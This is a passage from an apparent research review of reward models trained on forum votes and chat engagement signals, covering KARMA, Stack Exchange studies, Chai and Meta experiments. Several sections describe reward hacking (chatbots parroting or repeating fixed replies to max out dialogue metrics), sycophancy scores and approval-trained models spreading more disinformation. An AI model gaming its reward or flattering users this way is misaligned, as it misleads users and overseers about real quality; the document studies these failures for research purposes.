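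This is good evidence that the subject of the discussion matters little within Stack Exchange. But all its boards have the same voting buttons, accept button and general rules, and many people use several boards. The paper limits the finding to "users within the same forum community". Between forums, accuracy varied by 7.7 points on users' choices and by 17.2 points on RMB. So the results suggest that a score can carry over to a new subject and still depend heavily on which site the votes came from.

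To separate the effect of subject from the effect of site, researchers could train one model on programming questions from Reddit and another on an equal number from Stack Overflow, Stack Exchange's programming board. If the Reddit model then performed as well as the other, the mixture of subjects on Reddit would explain much of the gap. If it still performed worse, the cause would more likely be the voters, the moderation or the way the site collects votes.

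### Why might votes on technical answers carry over better?

The simplest explanation is that readers can check a technical answer. Someone who upvotes a piece of code may have run it, while an upvote for a joke shows only that the reader liked it. Many Stack Overflow voters also presumably found the page because they had the same problem, so they judge the answer from nearly the same position as the asker.

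The site's rules may matter too. Wang and colleagues found relatively few very short replies on Stack Exchange and think strict moderation explains this. Moderators would probably remove a one-line quip about fallen tomato seedlings before it could collect 80 points.

The Reddit model came closest to the Stack Exchange model on the tests of correctness, where its advantage over chance was 78% of the Stack Exchange model's, compared with 40% on users' choices and 36% on RMB. It should have fallen furthest behind on those tests if readers' ability to check answers were the whole explanation. The results for the 170 other boards also show that a model can do equally well without programming or mathematics. These findings make it more likely that the important difference is the habit of answering the question. The evidence isn't strong, because the correctness tests were hard for all these models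 and small differences there are difficult to interpret.

Wang and colleagues also tried to clean the vote data by scoring both replies in each pair with an existing Qwen reward model and discarding the pairs where its scores contradicted the votes. This raised the Quora model's accuracy on RewardBench from 69.0% to 85.4%, but the Stack Exchange model's only from 84.4% to 84.9%. They take this as a sign that Stack Exchange votes are more reliable than Quora votes.

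The filter makes it hard to know whether Quora contains a good signal under a lot of noise. In every pair the filter keeps, the vote matches the reward model's ranking, so training on those pairs amounts to copying the reward model. When Wang and colleagues trained on discarded pairs instead, accuracy on RewardBench fell to between 16% and 20%, far below chance, as we would expect from a model that had learned the reward model's rankings in reverse.

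The size of the lead in votes mattered less. Models trained on pairs with a lead of one or two votes matched 63.1% of users' choices, and those trained on leads of 11 or more matched 62.5%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the size of the lead doesn't matter, which is fair for users' choices. But the models trained on larger leads scored higher on RewardBench (85.2% against 79.9%) and lower on RM-Bench (71.1% against 75.2%).

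These tests mostly concern assistants that answer questions or carry out tasks, so they don't show whether a score learned from Stack Exchange votes could judge replies to someone who wants comfort after a bad day. Voters there have seen few such replies, and moderators would probably delete them.

### More votes and larger models

Wang and colleagues next trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. With more data, all three became steadily better at rejecting replies with inserted errors and replies that were well written but off topic. The 72B model improved on all six tests of correctness, the 7B model on some, and the 1.5B model on none. KARMA's reward model has about a billion parameters, fewer than any of these.

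Training on more votes did not make the models better at predicting people's preferences. Their loss levelled off early or rose on three sets of judgements: Chatbot Arena users' choices, trained annotators' ratings in the HelpSteer2 dataset, and GPT-4's judgements in RMB.

Wang and colleagues suspect that length is part of the reason. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of Stack Exchange pairs where the longer answer had won, but only 57% where the shorter one had. Accuracy then rose on pairs where the shorter answer had won and stayed about the same on the others, so the model came to rely less on length. That should make it a better judge, but it lowers accuracy on tests where the raters favour long replies.

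Length can't be the whole explanation, because more votes didn't help on the HelpSteer2 ratings either, where correcting for length and formatting hardly changed the results. Even on Chatbot Arena, where the correction put the 72B model ahead of the 7B one, additional training still didn't help. Perhaps Stack Exchange votes contain only limited information about what chat users like, and the models had already learned most of it.

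Some of the forum-trained model's disagreements with users may also come from users' mistakes. In one example, a user asked whether a + c always divides b + d when a divides b and c divides d. The user preferred a reply with a false proof to one with a correct counterexample (2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13). The model scored the counterexample higher. Wang and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the point, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

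### Gains after fine-tuning

Training on forum votes was more consistently useful as a first stage, before fine-tuning on assistant preferences. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on three sets of assistant preferences, with and without first training them on the 15 million votes. The table gives the 72B model's accuracy in percent, first without the forum stage and then with it.

| Test | HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | UltraFeedback (100,000) | RLHFlow (800,000) |
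|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena users' choices | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| Helpfulness in RMB | 77.8 → 78.5 | 79.8 → 81.7 | 79.3 → 80.9 |
| Correct mathematics | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Well-written but faulty replies (OffsetBias) | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |

The gains of more than 5% on many tests reported in the paper's summary are relative, so the increase from 69.9 to 77.2 counts as 10%. On users' choices, the gain was 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points, and the 7B model also improved on all three datasets, by 0.6 to 1.6 points.

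For the figures in the table, Wang and colleagues combined each model's score with differences in length and formatting, using weights fitted to the test data. They did this for the models without a forum stage too, so length alone doesn't explain the small gains from the forum votes.

Without that correction, the forum stage seems to help much more with misleading replies. A 7B model fine-tuned on HelpSteer2 scored 63.8% on OffsetBias without the forum stage and 82.4% with it. HelpSteer2's seven thousand comparisons alone apparently weren't enough to stop the model from favouring replies that merely looked good.

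The gains were generally smallest with the largest dataset, as we would expect if forum votes partly substitute for assistant comparisons. But the three datasets also differ in source and quality, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. Fine-tuning on subsets of 500, 1,000 and 3,000 pairs from HelpSteer2 would show that effect more clearly.

Some of the improvement may also have come from training on the text of millions of Stack Exchange answers, regardless of their votes. Askell's team tested this by training on the text alone, which hardly helped. Wang and colleagues don't report such a control, and their models are much newer. Repeating the forum stage with randomly shuffled votes would show how much of the improvement depends on the votes.

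Better reward models also led to better chat models in the Qwen team's own tests. The team fine-tuned two 72B reward models on internal preference data, one with earlier training on forum data and one without, and used each to train a chat model. The forum training raised the chat model's score from 73.5 to 78.1 for creative writing and from 56.6 to 64.5 for code, but only from 70.3 to 71.4 for open-ended questions.

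These results are only partly encouraging for a Reddit-trained model such as KARMA's. All of Wang's fine-tuning experiments started from Stack Exchange votes, which had already proved much better than Reddit's. Askell's team found that Reddit pairs helped with summaries, but only when the model also learned to predict the text. The benefit of their combined data appeared only in models above about a billion parameters, which is roughly the size of KARMA's reward model.

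## Training a chat model against the classifier

Scott and Roberts didn't fine-tune KARMA's reward model on assistant preferences. They used its score directly as the reward for training six chat models.

### Six models and two sets of prompts

The six policies come from three families of open models: Falcon (1 and 7 billion parameters), Pythia (70 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion) and Meta's LLaMA (8 billion). Scott and Roberts trained two versions of each with PPO. One version wrote replies to prompts from UltraChat, a collection of machine-generated chat conversations, and the other wrote replies to Reddit threads. The same text-only classifier scored both. The UltraChat version's PPO training included no Reddit threads, so Reddit could influence that training only through the reward.

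Each run used about 100,000 examples in batches of ten, with a KL penalty of 0.5. Scott and Roberts left LLaMA 1B out of the policies because the reward model is itself a fine-tuned LLaMA 1B. They expected a LLaMA 1B policy to "reward hack", or raise its score by exploiting the classifier's mistakes instead of writing better replies.

Scott and Roberts say that they put the chat prompts into the same format as the Reddit data, but they don't say what they used in place of the rival replies, which UltraChat doesn't have. They also don't report how long the trained models' replies were or how much the reward rose during training, and they give no example replies.

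All the experiments together took 20 GPU hours and included 14 PPO runs, two of them with a different reward model. If each run used 100,000 examples, the models wrote and learned from about 19 replies per second of GPU time, which is very fast for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Either the replies were short or not every run used 100,000 examples.

### What changed on the benchmarks

Scott and Roberts ran seven automatic benchmarks on the models before and after training. The table shows three of them. Each cell gives the score before training, after training on chat prompts, and after training on Reddit threads.

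| Model | Humour recognition (higher is better) | Toxicity (lower is better) | TruthfulQA (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | 0.498 / 0.514 / 0.527 | 0.058 / 0.041 / 0.070 | −23.3 / −34.6 / −31.1 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.512 / 0.528 / 0.535 | 0.068 / 0.038 / 0.078 | −21.6 / −35.1 / −38.4 |
| LLaMA 8B | 0.509 / 0.512 / 0.516 | 0.069 / 0.070 / 0.093 | −23.0 / −36.2 / −31.0 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.489 / 0.500 / 0.500 | 0.095 / 0.061 / 0.028 | −17.5 / −19.4 / −5.4 |
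| Pythia 1B | 0.500 / 0.501 / 0.501 | 0.071 / 0.053 / 0.037 | −23.2 / −37.4 / −5.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.499 / 0.510 / 0.515 | 0.078 / 0.039 / 0.057 | −26.8 / −34.9 / −21.0 |

The main evidence that the models got better at "reading the room" is their humour scores. All six rose in both versions, but they started at chance and stayed close to it. Annamoradnejad and Zoghi (2020), in *ColBERT*, built the benchmark from 100,000 jokes and 100,000 news headlines, so guessing gets half of them right. Even a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words, reached an accuracy of 0.876 after training on the task. KARMA's models had no such training and shouldn't be expected to match that, but the best reached only 0.535.

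Each item in the benchmark is a single text of about 10 to 18 words, and the model only has to decide whether it is a joke. Scott and Roberts describe the benchmark as a measure of recognising and generating humour in conversation, but it contains no conversations. A model could get better at this task and still joke in response to a serious question, such as one about tax returns.

The jokes also come from Reddit, mostly r/jokes and r/cleanjokes, while the headlines come from the Huffington Post. So a model could improve by learning what Reddit posts sound like. The average gain was 1.5 percentage points after training on Reddit threads and 1.0 after training on chat prompts, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

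Some of the gains are too small to mean much. Annamoradnejad and Zoghi set aside 40,000 texts for testing. If KARMA's models were tested on those texts and their answers before and after training were independent, a gain under 0.007 would be within the margin of error. The gains for LLaMA 8B (0.003) and Pythia 1B (0.001) are both below that. The margin would be narrower if the two sets of answers were mostly the same. Scott and Roberts report that the gains are significant at p < 0.01 in a Wilcoxon test, but neither the paired nor the unpaired version can give a value that low from the six pairs of scores in the table. They must have used more data, perhaps the results for individual texts, but they don't say what.

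The second test of social understanding was sorting texts by sentiment. After training on chat prompts, five models improved by between 0.005 and 0.053, and LLaMA 8B fell from 0.532 to 0.526. After training on Reddit threads, one model improved, one stayed the same and four got worse. If the reward had taught the models to read tone, it would be odd for real Reddit conversations to make most of them worse at it. Scott and Roberts suggest that the chat prompts were more like the texts in the sentiment test.

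#### Toxicity, bias and agreement

To measure toxicity, an automatic classifier scored the models' continuations of text openings from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. Training on chat prompts lowered the score in five of the six models, by almost half in Falcon 7B and Pythia 6.9B, and left LLaMA 8B almost unchanged. This result is more convincing than the one on humour, and it goes against the worry that a model rewarded for Reddit karma will become abusive.

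Training on Reddit threads raised toxicity in both Falcon models and in LLaMA 8B but lowered it in all three Pythia models, so direct exposure to Reddit wasn't reliably worse. The toxicity scores also don't measure the quality of the text, so a model that continued every prompt with "That sounds nice" would appear very safe.

The bias benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, compares the probabilities a model gives to a stereotyped sentence and a version that goes against the stereotype. Scott and Roberts treat a lower score as better, and training on chat prompts lowered it in all six models. But five models were already below zero before training, so they already gave the anti-stereotyped sentences higher probability. Pythia 70M went from −0.192 to −2.070. If the aim is a model that favors neither version, these five moved in the wrong direction. Scott and Roberts also found that racial bias didn't fall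 even without direct exposure to Reddit, and they think this bias comes from the reward model.

Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right, fell in both Falcon models, from 0.482 to 0.383 and from 0.470 to 0.355. The Pythia models' scores stayed near zero. LLaMA 8B's score rose from 0.998 to 1.011, which Scott and Roberts call "a large increase", although it's about a tenth the size of the fall in Falcon 7B. They don't define the score's scale, but it can't be a simple share of answers because it goes above 1.

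### Did the models become less truthful?

TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. All six scores got worse after training on chat prompts. Scott and Roberts conclude that the reward itself favours replies that repeat misconceptions, since these models weren't trained on Reddit threads during PPO. This is plausible, because voters in many subreddits can't check an answer, and a confident wrong one may get upvotes.

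In the abstract, they go further and write that factuality fell "across all conditions". Their own results contradict this, because all three Pythia models improved after training on Reddit threads.

Two of those improvements look suspicious. Pythia 70M ended at −5.435 and Pythia 1B at −5.436, although one model is about 14 times the size of the other and they began almost six points apart. Their bias scores also ended identical, at −0.321. Training might have destroyed both models in the same way. For example, a model that finds every word equally probable gives scores that depend only on the number of words, whatever its size. But the two models' sentiment scores barely changed and still differ from each other, so the models can't have collapsed completely. A mix-up in the evaluation would explain the match at least as well. Until someone reruns these two models, their apparent gain in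 truthfulness is no evidence for the method, and their low toxicity after training on Reddit threads is hard to trust too.

The scale is another problem, because accuracy on a benchmark lies between 0 and 1, and these scores lie between −5 and −38. They look like log-probabilities of reference answers, though Scott and Roberts don't say so. If so, a lower score means only that the model has become less likely to write that exact answer. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of a true answer from −23 to −34 and that of a false answer from −25 to −40. The true answer's lead grows from 2 to 6, so the model is more likely to choose it over the false one, even though its score drops by 11. Training a model to write short, casual replies might well lower the probability of every carefully worded reference answer, true or false.

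The size of the drop is also strange given the KL penalty. Under the best possible policy, a reply's probability can change by at most a factor of e², so its log-probability can move by at most 2. Five of the six models' scores fell by between 8 and 14. The penalty applies only to the training prompts, so the models could have changed more on TruthfulQA's questions, and the limit wouldn't hold if the training code rescaled the rewards. But if the scores are log-probabilities, something in the training besides the reward must have contributed to the drop.

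#### Forgetting and family resemblance

Scott and Roberts considered one possible cause of the TruthfulQA results, catastrophic forgetting, where training on a new task damages what a model already knew. They checked for it with MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice exam questions. Scores fell by at most 0.010 after training on chat prompts, so they think forgetting is an unlikely cause.

MMLU scores can show that knowledge survived training for only half of the models. The Pythia models scored between 0.198 and 0.248 before training, below the 0.25 expected from guessing, so they had no measurable knowledge to lose. Scores for the other three fell by 0.002 (Falcon 1B), 0.010 (Falcon 7B) and 0.004 (LLaMA 8B), which is good evidence that their knowledge survived. After training on Reddit threads, the losses were larger, at 0.024, 0.030 and 0.009. But MMLU tests whether a model can pick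 the right option, which is a different skill from writing a true answer. PPO could have damaged the models' writing without lowering their MMLU scores, in which case the cause might be the training procedure rather than anything about karma.

LLaMA 8B's results differed from the other models' on sentiment, toxicity and sycophancy. Scott and Roberts suspect that it could exploit the reward more easily because the reward model belongs to the same family, and they advise caution about its results. They could be right, but one LLaMA policy and one LLaMA reward model aren't enough to distinguish a family effect from a peculiarity of LLaMA 8B. A second reward model, built on Pythia, would help test this. If the unusual results then shifted from LLaMA 8B to the Pythia policies, the family explanation would be much more plausible.

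### Adding the community and time to the reward

Scott and Roberts also trained two policies against the version of the classifier that took the community's name and the posting time as inputs. That version predicted karma better, but they claim it was a worse reward.

| Model | Benchmark | Before training | Text-only reward | Reward with community and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | Humour recognition | 0.498 | 0.514 | 0.491 |
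| Falcon 1B | Bias | −0.133 | −0.239 | −0.226 |
| Falcon 1B | Toxicity | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.100 |
| Falcon 1B | Sycophancy | 0.482 | 0.383 | 0.593 |
| Pythia 1B | Humour recognition | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.499 |
| Pythia 1B | Bias | −0.200 | −0.431 | −0.300 |
| Pythia 1B | Toxicity | 0.071 | 0.053 | −0.018 |
| Pythia 1B | Sycophancy | −0.002 | −0.012 | −0.015 |

For Falcon 1B, toxicity and sycophancy fell with the text-only reward but rose well above their starting points with the reward that included the community and time. For Pythia 1B, humour recognition is at chance in every column, and both toxicity and sycophancy were lower with the reward that included the community and time than with the text-only one.

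The negative toxicity score can't be right, though, if it's on the same scale as the paper's other toxicity scores. It could be a change from the starting point, in which case Pythia 1B's toxicity would be 0.071 − 0.018 = 0.053, the same as with the text-only reward.

So the clear harm appears in only one model, which has a billion parameters. PPO results vary from run to run, and Scott and Roberts don't report repeated runs for this comparison. They also leave out sentiment, TruthfulQA and MMLU. A finding that the reward with metadata didn't affect truthfulness would have changed the conclusion a lot.

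A more basic difficulty is that Scott and Roberts don't say what the classifier received in the subreddit and posting-time fields. The comparison presumably used chat prompts throughout, since the figures for the text-only reward match those from the chat prompts, and a prompt from UltraChat has no subreddit or posting time. The meaning of the result depends on what those two fields contained.

If they left the fields blank, the classifier's scores might have been poor simply because it had seen no such inputs in training. The text-only classifier did not have this problem. If they filled in the same subreddit and hour every time, they trained the policy to please that subreddit at that hour. If they chose a subreddit at random, a question about tax returns might have been labeled as a post from a knitting forum.

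Even a fixed community that adds the same amount to every reply's log-odds could weaken the training signal. Suppose two replies' log-odds of being rewarding differ by 1. In a community where they are 0 and 1, the classifier outputs 0.50 and 0.73, a gap of 0.23. In a community where nearly every reply counts as rewarding, they might be 3 and 4, and the outputs would be 0.95 and 0.98, a gap of 0.03. PPO would then have about an eighth of the signal to learn from, with as much noise as before.

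Scott and Roberts attribute the poor results to shortcuts, but missing fields could also explain them. A developer could separate the two explanations by hiding the name and time in half of the training examples, so that the classifier learns to handle blanks. If it still made a worse reward, the shortcut explanation would be much stronger.

### What another reward might have done

No one rated conversations with any of these models, so the experiment can show that the models changed but not that users would prefer the new versions. The benchmarks also don't directly measure how well a reply fits a conversation.

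There is also no second experiment to rely on. In the abstract of *Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Language Models with Social Feedback*, their paper for the FLAIRS conference in May 2026, Scott and Roberts report improved humour and engagement, similar reasoning ability, and shifts in toxicity and bias. But in KARMA, they write that the same paper provides "no execution or empirical evaluation". These descriptions contradict each other, perhaps because they refer to different drafts. Either way, the method and the authors are the same, so the abstract shouldn't count as a replication.

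The experiment also has no control reward. Every trained policy was optimized for a reward learned from karma, and the only comparison without karma is the untrained model. Any effect of PPO itself, or of a simple habit such as writing longer replies, would therefore look like an effect of karma in the tables.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, ran the missing control using votes from another forum, Stack Exchange. They trained a reward model on 100,000 pairs of answers ranked by upvotes, then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with PPO. As the control, they trained the same starting model with a reward that depended only on how close the answer came to 250 tokens. A panel of simulated judges, built on OpenAI models, compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's on 500 questions.

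| Method | Average length in tokens | Wins against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with the upvote reward | 257 | 58% |
| PPO with the length reward | 252 | 59% |
| No training, longest of eight answers | 249 | 57% |

With 500 questions, differences of one or two points are too small to be meaningful, so all three methods did equally well. The first row alone would have looked like good evidence that training with upvotes improves a model's answers. Singhal and colleagues warn that the simulated judges may prefer long answers, and people might have seen a difference between the methods.

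Longer answers explained only part of the rise in the upvote reward. When Singhal and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, 53% of the rise remained, compared with 2% for a reward model trained on human comparisons of answers to general questions. They attribute part of this difference to the Stack Exchange answers starting close to the length limit, which left them less room to grow. Nobody has published the same breakdown for KARMA.

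KARMA's KL penalty may have been too strong, which would explain why humour barely changed. Its coefficient was 0.5, whereas Singhal and colleagues used 0.04, called 0.12 high, and found that larger values kept the training from working properly. The effect of a coefficient depends on the size of the reward, but the average reward in the Stack Exchange runs went from 0.05 to 0.74, so the scales are not wildly different.

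Even a reward that carries no information can change a model's scores. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards, describes the best-known example. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, gained 21.4 points on the MATH-500 benchmark when its rewards were random and 29.1 points when they marked correct answers.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that the model had already memorised the benchmark. When they gave it the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. When they generated new arithmetic problems that couldn't have been in the training data, correct rewards produced steady gains but rewards decided by a coin flip did not. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as unsettled, since other researchers have seen gains from random rewards in other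 models.

Random rewards can also make a model worse. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in a simplified setting where the researchers could control the model, the prompts and the reward separately. Random rewards on a broad range of prompts made the outputs more random and sharply reduced the model's abilities. UltraChat also covers a broad range of prompts, so a run with shuffled karma labels might have lowered the TruthfulQA scores just as much. These studies used mathematics and artificial sequences, so they don't establish what would have happened with KARMA, but they do show why a comparison with the untrained model isn't enough.

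### How a policy exploits a score

Reward hacking is also called over-optimisation. In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) caused it on purpose to find weaknesses in automatic dialogue metrics.

Researchers used reinforcement learning to train Blenderbot, a chatbot from Meta, to get the highest possible score from one metric at a time. They did this for six metrics on three sets of conversations, each time doing ten runs of 7,500 updates and keeping the run with the highest score. In every case the chatbot ended up with one of three tricks: repeating part of the conversation ("parrot"), giving the same reply to everything ("fixed response"), or filling a template with words from the conversation ("pattern").

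A metric called MAUDE, for example, gave the reply "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" an average score of 0.985 across the DailyDialog conversations. Replies written by people averaged 0.898. The trained chatbot gave the car reply 99% of the time, whatever the other person had said.

A metric that agreed with human ratings could still score parroted replies too highly. One version of USR, which learned to tell real replies from random ones, had a rank correlation of 0.561 with crowd workers' ratings on DailyDialog, but it gave parroted replies an average score of 0.998 and human replies 0.928. The correlation didn't reveal this mistake because the crowd workers had rated replies from ordinary chatbots and people, who hardly ever repeat a whole conversation back.

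The worst case was ATT, a metric by several of the researchers behind DialogRPT. Its highest-scoring fixed response for DailyDialog was a jumble of exclamation marks, asterisks and words such as "freaking", which averaged 0.435, compared with 0.0006 for human replies. The six metrics didn't include DialogRPT or any other classifier trained on votes. But DialogRPT depends on a separate judgement of human-likeness to filter out nonsense, and ATT shows how badly a metric meant to recognise human writing can fail when responses are optimised to score well on it.

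A metric can be exploitable even if a search finds no exploit. When trained against another version of USR, the chatbot settled on a template that scored 7.09 on DailyDialog, below the human average of 7.90. The metric looked fairly robust until Deriu and colleagues tried copying the conversation, which scored 9.43.

KARMA's policies probably didn't collapse like this, because KARMA limits any increase in a reply's probability to a factor of 7.4. A reply that had a one-in-a-billion chance before training could rise to at most 7.4 in a billion. The training objective that Deriu and colleagues describe has no KL penalty, so nothing held their chatbot near its starting point.

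The penalty is much less help against a habit that is already common. Say that a model answers 10% of practical questions with a quip, that the classifier scores the quips at 1, and that it scores the useful answers at 0. Under the best possible policy, the share of quips becomes

0.1 × 7.4 / (0.1 × 7.4 + 0.9) ≈ 0.45

so the model now answers almost half of the questions with a quip. Real scores would be less extreme and the shift smaller. But every one of those quips could be fluent, polite and different from the last, and none of KARMA's benchmarks would pick up the change. Someone would have to read the replies.

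### Other models trained for approval

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a very similar method to advertising. The researchers trained a reward model on pairs of ads and how well they performed, then used it to train a language model with PPO. The reward model picked the better-performing ad in about 57% of new pairs. The language model tended to write longer and longer text, so the researchers subtracted a length penalty from the reward. They also saw signs of over-optimisation. These shortcuts appeared even though the source and the target are nearly the same (the feedback came from Facebook ads, and the model writes Facebook ads).

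Another approach is to predict how a particular user will react. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) uses logs from a Chinese platform with 2.5 million users to train a language model that predicts whether someone would like, share, save or dislike an item, given that person's last 150 interactions. It then uses the predictions as a source of rewards. This can avoid one weakness of karma, which averages the reactions of many spectators. But the users were reacting to posts with titles and tags, not to answers to their own questions.

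*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports the closest parallel to KARMA's result on truthfulness. El and Zou had two models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 users with different personalities, who chose between pairs of posts, and the models learned from the winning posts. In one version, the models also learned to predict the users' comments on each post. After that training, Qwen's posts beat the posts it wrote before training 57.5% of the time, and Llama's did 52.4% of the time.

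El and Zou then had GPT-4o check the posts for disinformation, such as an inflated death toll. For Qwen, the share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, reported in the abstract as a 188.6% increase. For Llama, it fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, so the average over the two models obscures opposite changes. Posts that encouraged harmful behaviour became more common for both models but stayed below 2%.

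The Llama result is a reason to doubt that gaining approval always makes a model less accurate. Llama produced far more disinformation than Qwen before training, and the gap was much smaller afterward, so a model's starting point may matter as much as the audience's preferences. The audience was also a language model. El and Zou asked people to compare sales pitches from before and after training, and the participants chose the new version in 520 of 925 cases, but no human reader judged the social media posts for appeal.

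## Engagement signals collected inside chat products

Reddit voters are mostly spectators, and most of the comments they vote on were written by people. A company that runs a chatbot can avoid both mismatches by recording how its users react to the bot. If the change of interface is the main obstacle for a forum-trained score, a score trained on these reactions should track quality much better. It should still track quality poorly if engagement is a poor measure of quality wherever it is collected.

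The comparison is imperfect because the signals in a private chat, such as whether the user writes again or taps a heart, may have faults that votes don't.

### Longer conversations on Chai

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained reward models on the behaviour of the app's users. In one version, they labelled a reply as engaging if the user then sent at least K more messages, with K usually 1 or 2. In another, they labelled a reply as engaging unless the user pressed the button to regenerate it. They also tried star ratings, which the app requests for 5% of replies.

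The reward models were fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, most of them with 124 million parameters. The chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that the team had fine-tuned on novels and other literature. For each message, it usually generated four candidate replies, and the user saw the one that the reward model scored highest.

In the main experiment, separate groups of at least 10,000 new users talked to the chatbot for 30 days, with either no reward model or one of three reward models. The table shows the changes relative to no reward model.

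| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The label that increased conversation length the most produced the smallest gain in user retention. According to the paper's abstract, an increase in conversation length of up to 70% "translates to" a rise in retention of more than 30%, but these figures come from different tests. The model with the 30.3% retention gain lengthened conversations by only 16.8%.

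The reward model also worked with Pygmalion, another fine-tuned version of GPT-J. Compared with the original chatbot without a reward model, Pygmalion's conversations were 16.4% longer without the reward model and 54.3% longer with it. The reward model therefore lengthened Pygmalion's conversations by about 33% (1.543 / 1.164 = 1.33), close to the 37% gain for the original chatbot in the same test, though both chatbots were from the same model family and were tested in the same app.

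But these tests measured only engagement. Irvine and colleagues argue that a social chatbot exists to entertain, so the right measures are how long people spend with it and whether they return. That is reasonable for a bot that plays a pirate, but less so for one that plays a mentor. Conversation length also depends on more than the content of the replies, since an artificial one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%. Nobody independently rated the replies, so the tests show that a score trained on engagement can raise engagement in the same app, but not whether the replies got better.

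The star ratings came closest to a direct judgement by users, but 84.3% of them were the maximum of four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2%, within the margin of error. One that predicted ratings of at least two stars lengthened them by 8.7%, so the ratings seem more useful for avoiding bad replies than for finding excellent ones.

### Asking raters about the replies

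In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) added the missing human ratings. They used 3.1 million messages that Meta's BlenderBot had sent to members of the public in 2022 and 2023. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict the user's reaction to a message. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and the classifier picked one.

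Crowd workers compared each of these replies with an ordinary BlenderBot reply and chose the more "sensible, engaging, and friendly" one. Five workers judged each pair, and none had taken part in the conversations. In the table, the lead is the share of pairs in which workers preferred the new reply minus the share in which they preferred the ordinary one. GPT-3.5 labeled whether each reply was controversial or unfriendly, and its labels matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time.

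| User reaction that the classifier predicted | Classifier accuracy | Lead with raters (points) | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any answer at all | 67.8% | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| At least 5 words | 62.4% | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| At least 20 words | 76.1% | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| At least 5 words, not negative | 60.3% | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
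| At least 5 words, positive | 67.0% | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| At least 5 words, joyful | 67.5% | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing replies by the predicted chance that the user answers at all brought no improvement that the raters could see. This signal is almost the same as Chai's continuation label with K = 1. The classifier was about as accurate as the one for joyful answers, so difficulty of prediction doesn't explain the result. Pang and colleagues suspect that the chosen replies sometimes provoked users into writing back. The scores may also have differed too little to separate good replies from ordinary ones, since ordinary BlenderBot replies already averaged 0.957 out of 1.

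The samples were small. The −1.0 comes from 100 comparisons and has a margin of error of about 16 points, so a real benefit is still possible. The leads of 12.0 and 9.5 come from 200 comparisons each, with margins of about 12 and 11 points. Pang and colleagues collected the second hundred only for signals that had done well enough in the first, which slightly favours those signals. The evidence that the joyful label halved controversial replies is stronger than the evidence for any of the leads. Fewer controversial replies aren't always better, though, because a bot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects that the user wants to discuss.

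Pang and colleagues also tried to predict how many messages or words the user would write in the rest of the conversation. They dropped those signals because their classifiers never reached 60% accuracy on balanced data, where guessing gets 50%. How long a conversation will last is apparently hard to predict from a single reply, which is a problem for anyone who wants to label each reply with the conversation's total length.

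### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta has also used reactions to train a general assistant. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a classifier to predict which replies from the Meta AI assistant would get a "Love" reaction, a heart that users attach to about 0.1% of messages. The researchers chose this signal partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later.

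Across ten versions of the assistant, the classifier's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. This is a correlation between averages for whole systems, like DialogRPT's 0.685 on DSTC9, so it doesn't show that the classifier can rank several replies to the same message.

They then used the score as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. With the largest weight on hearts, the rate rose by 28%, from about 1,000 to 1,280 hearts per million messages, while the average helpfulness score fell from 1.53 to 1.28. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on expert annotators' comparisons, so it is an independent measure of quality, though not a direct human rating of the new replies.

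The average helpfulness score fell by 0.25. Han and colleagues report this as a 16% fall, but the percentage means little because a score of this type has no natural zero. If these are raw Bradley–Terry scores, a reply with the new average score would have about a 44% chance of beating one with the old average. The loss was modest, but it happened even though training rewarded helpfulness directly.

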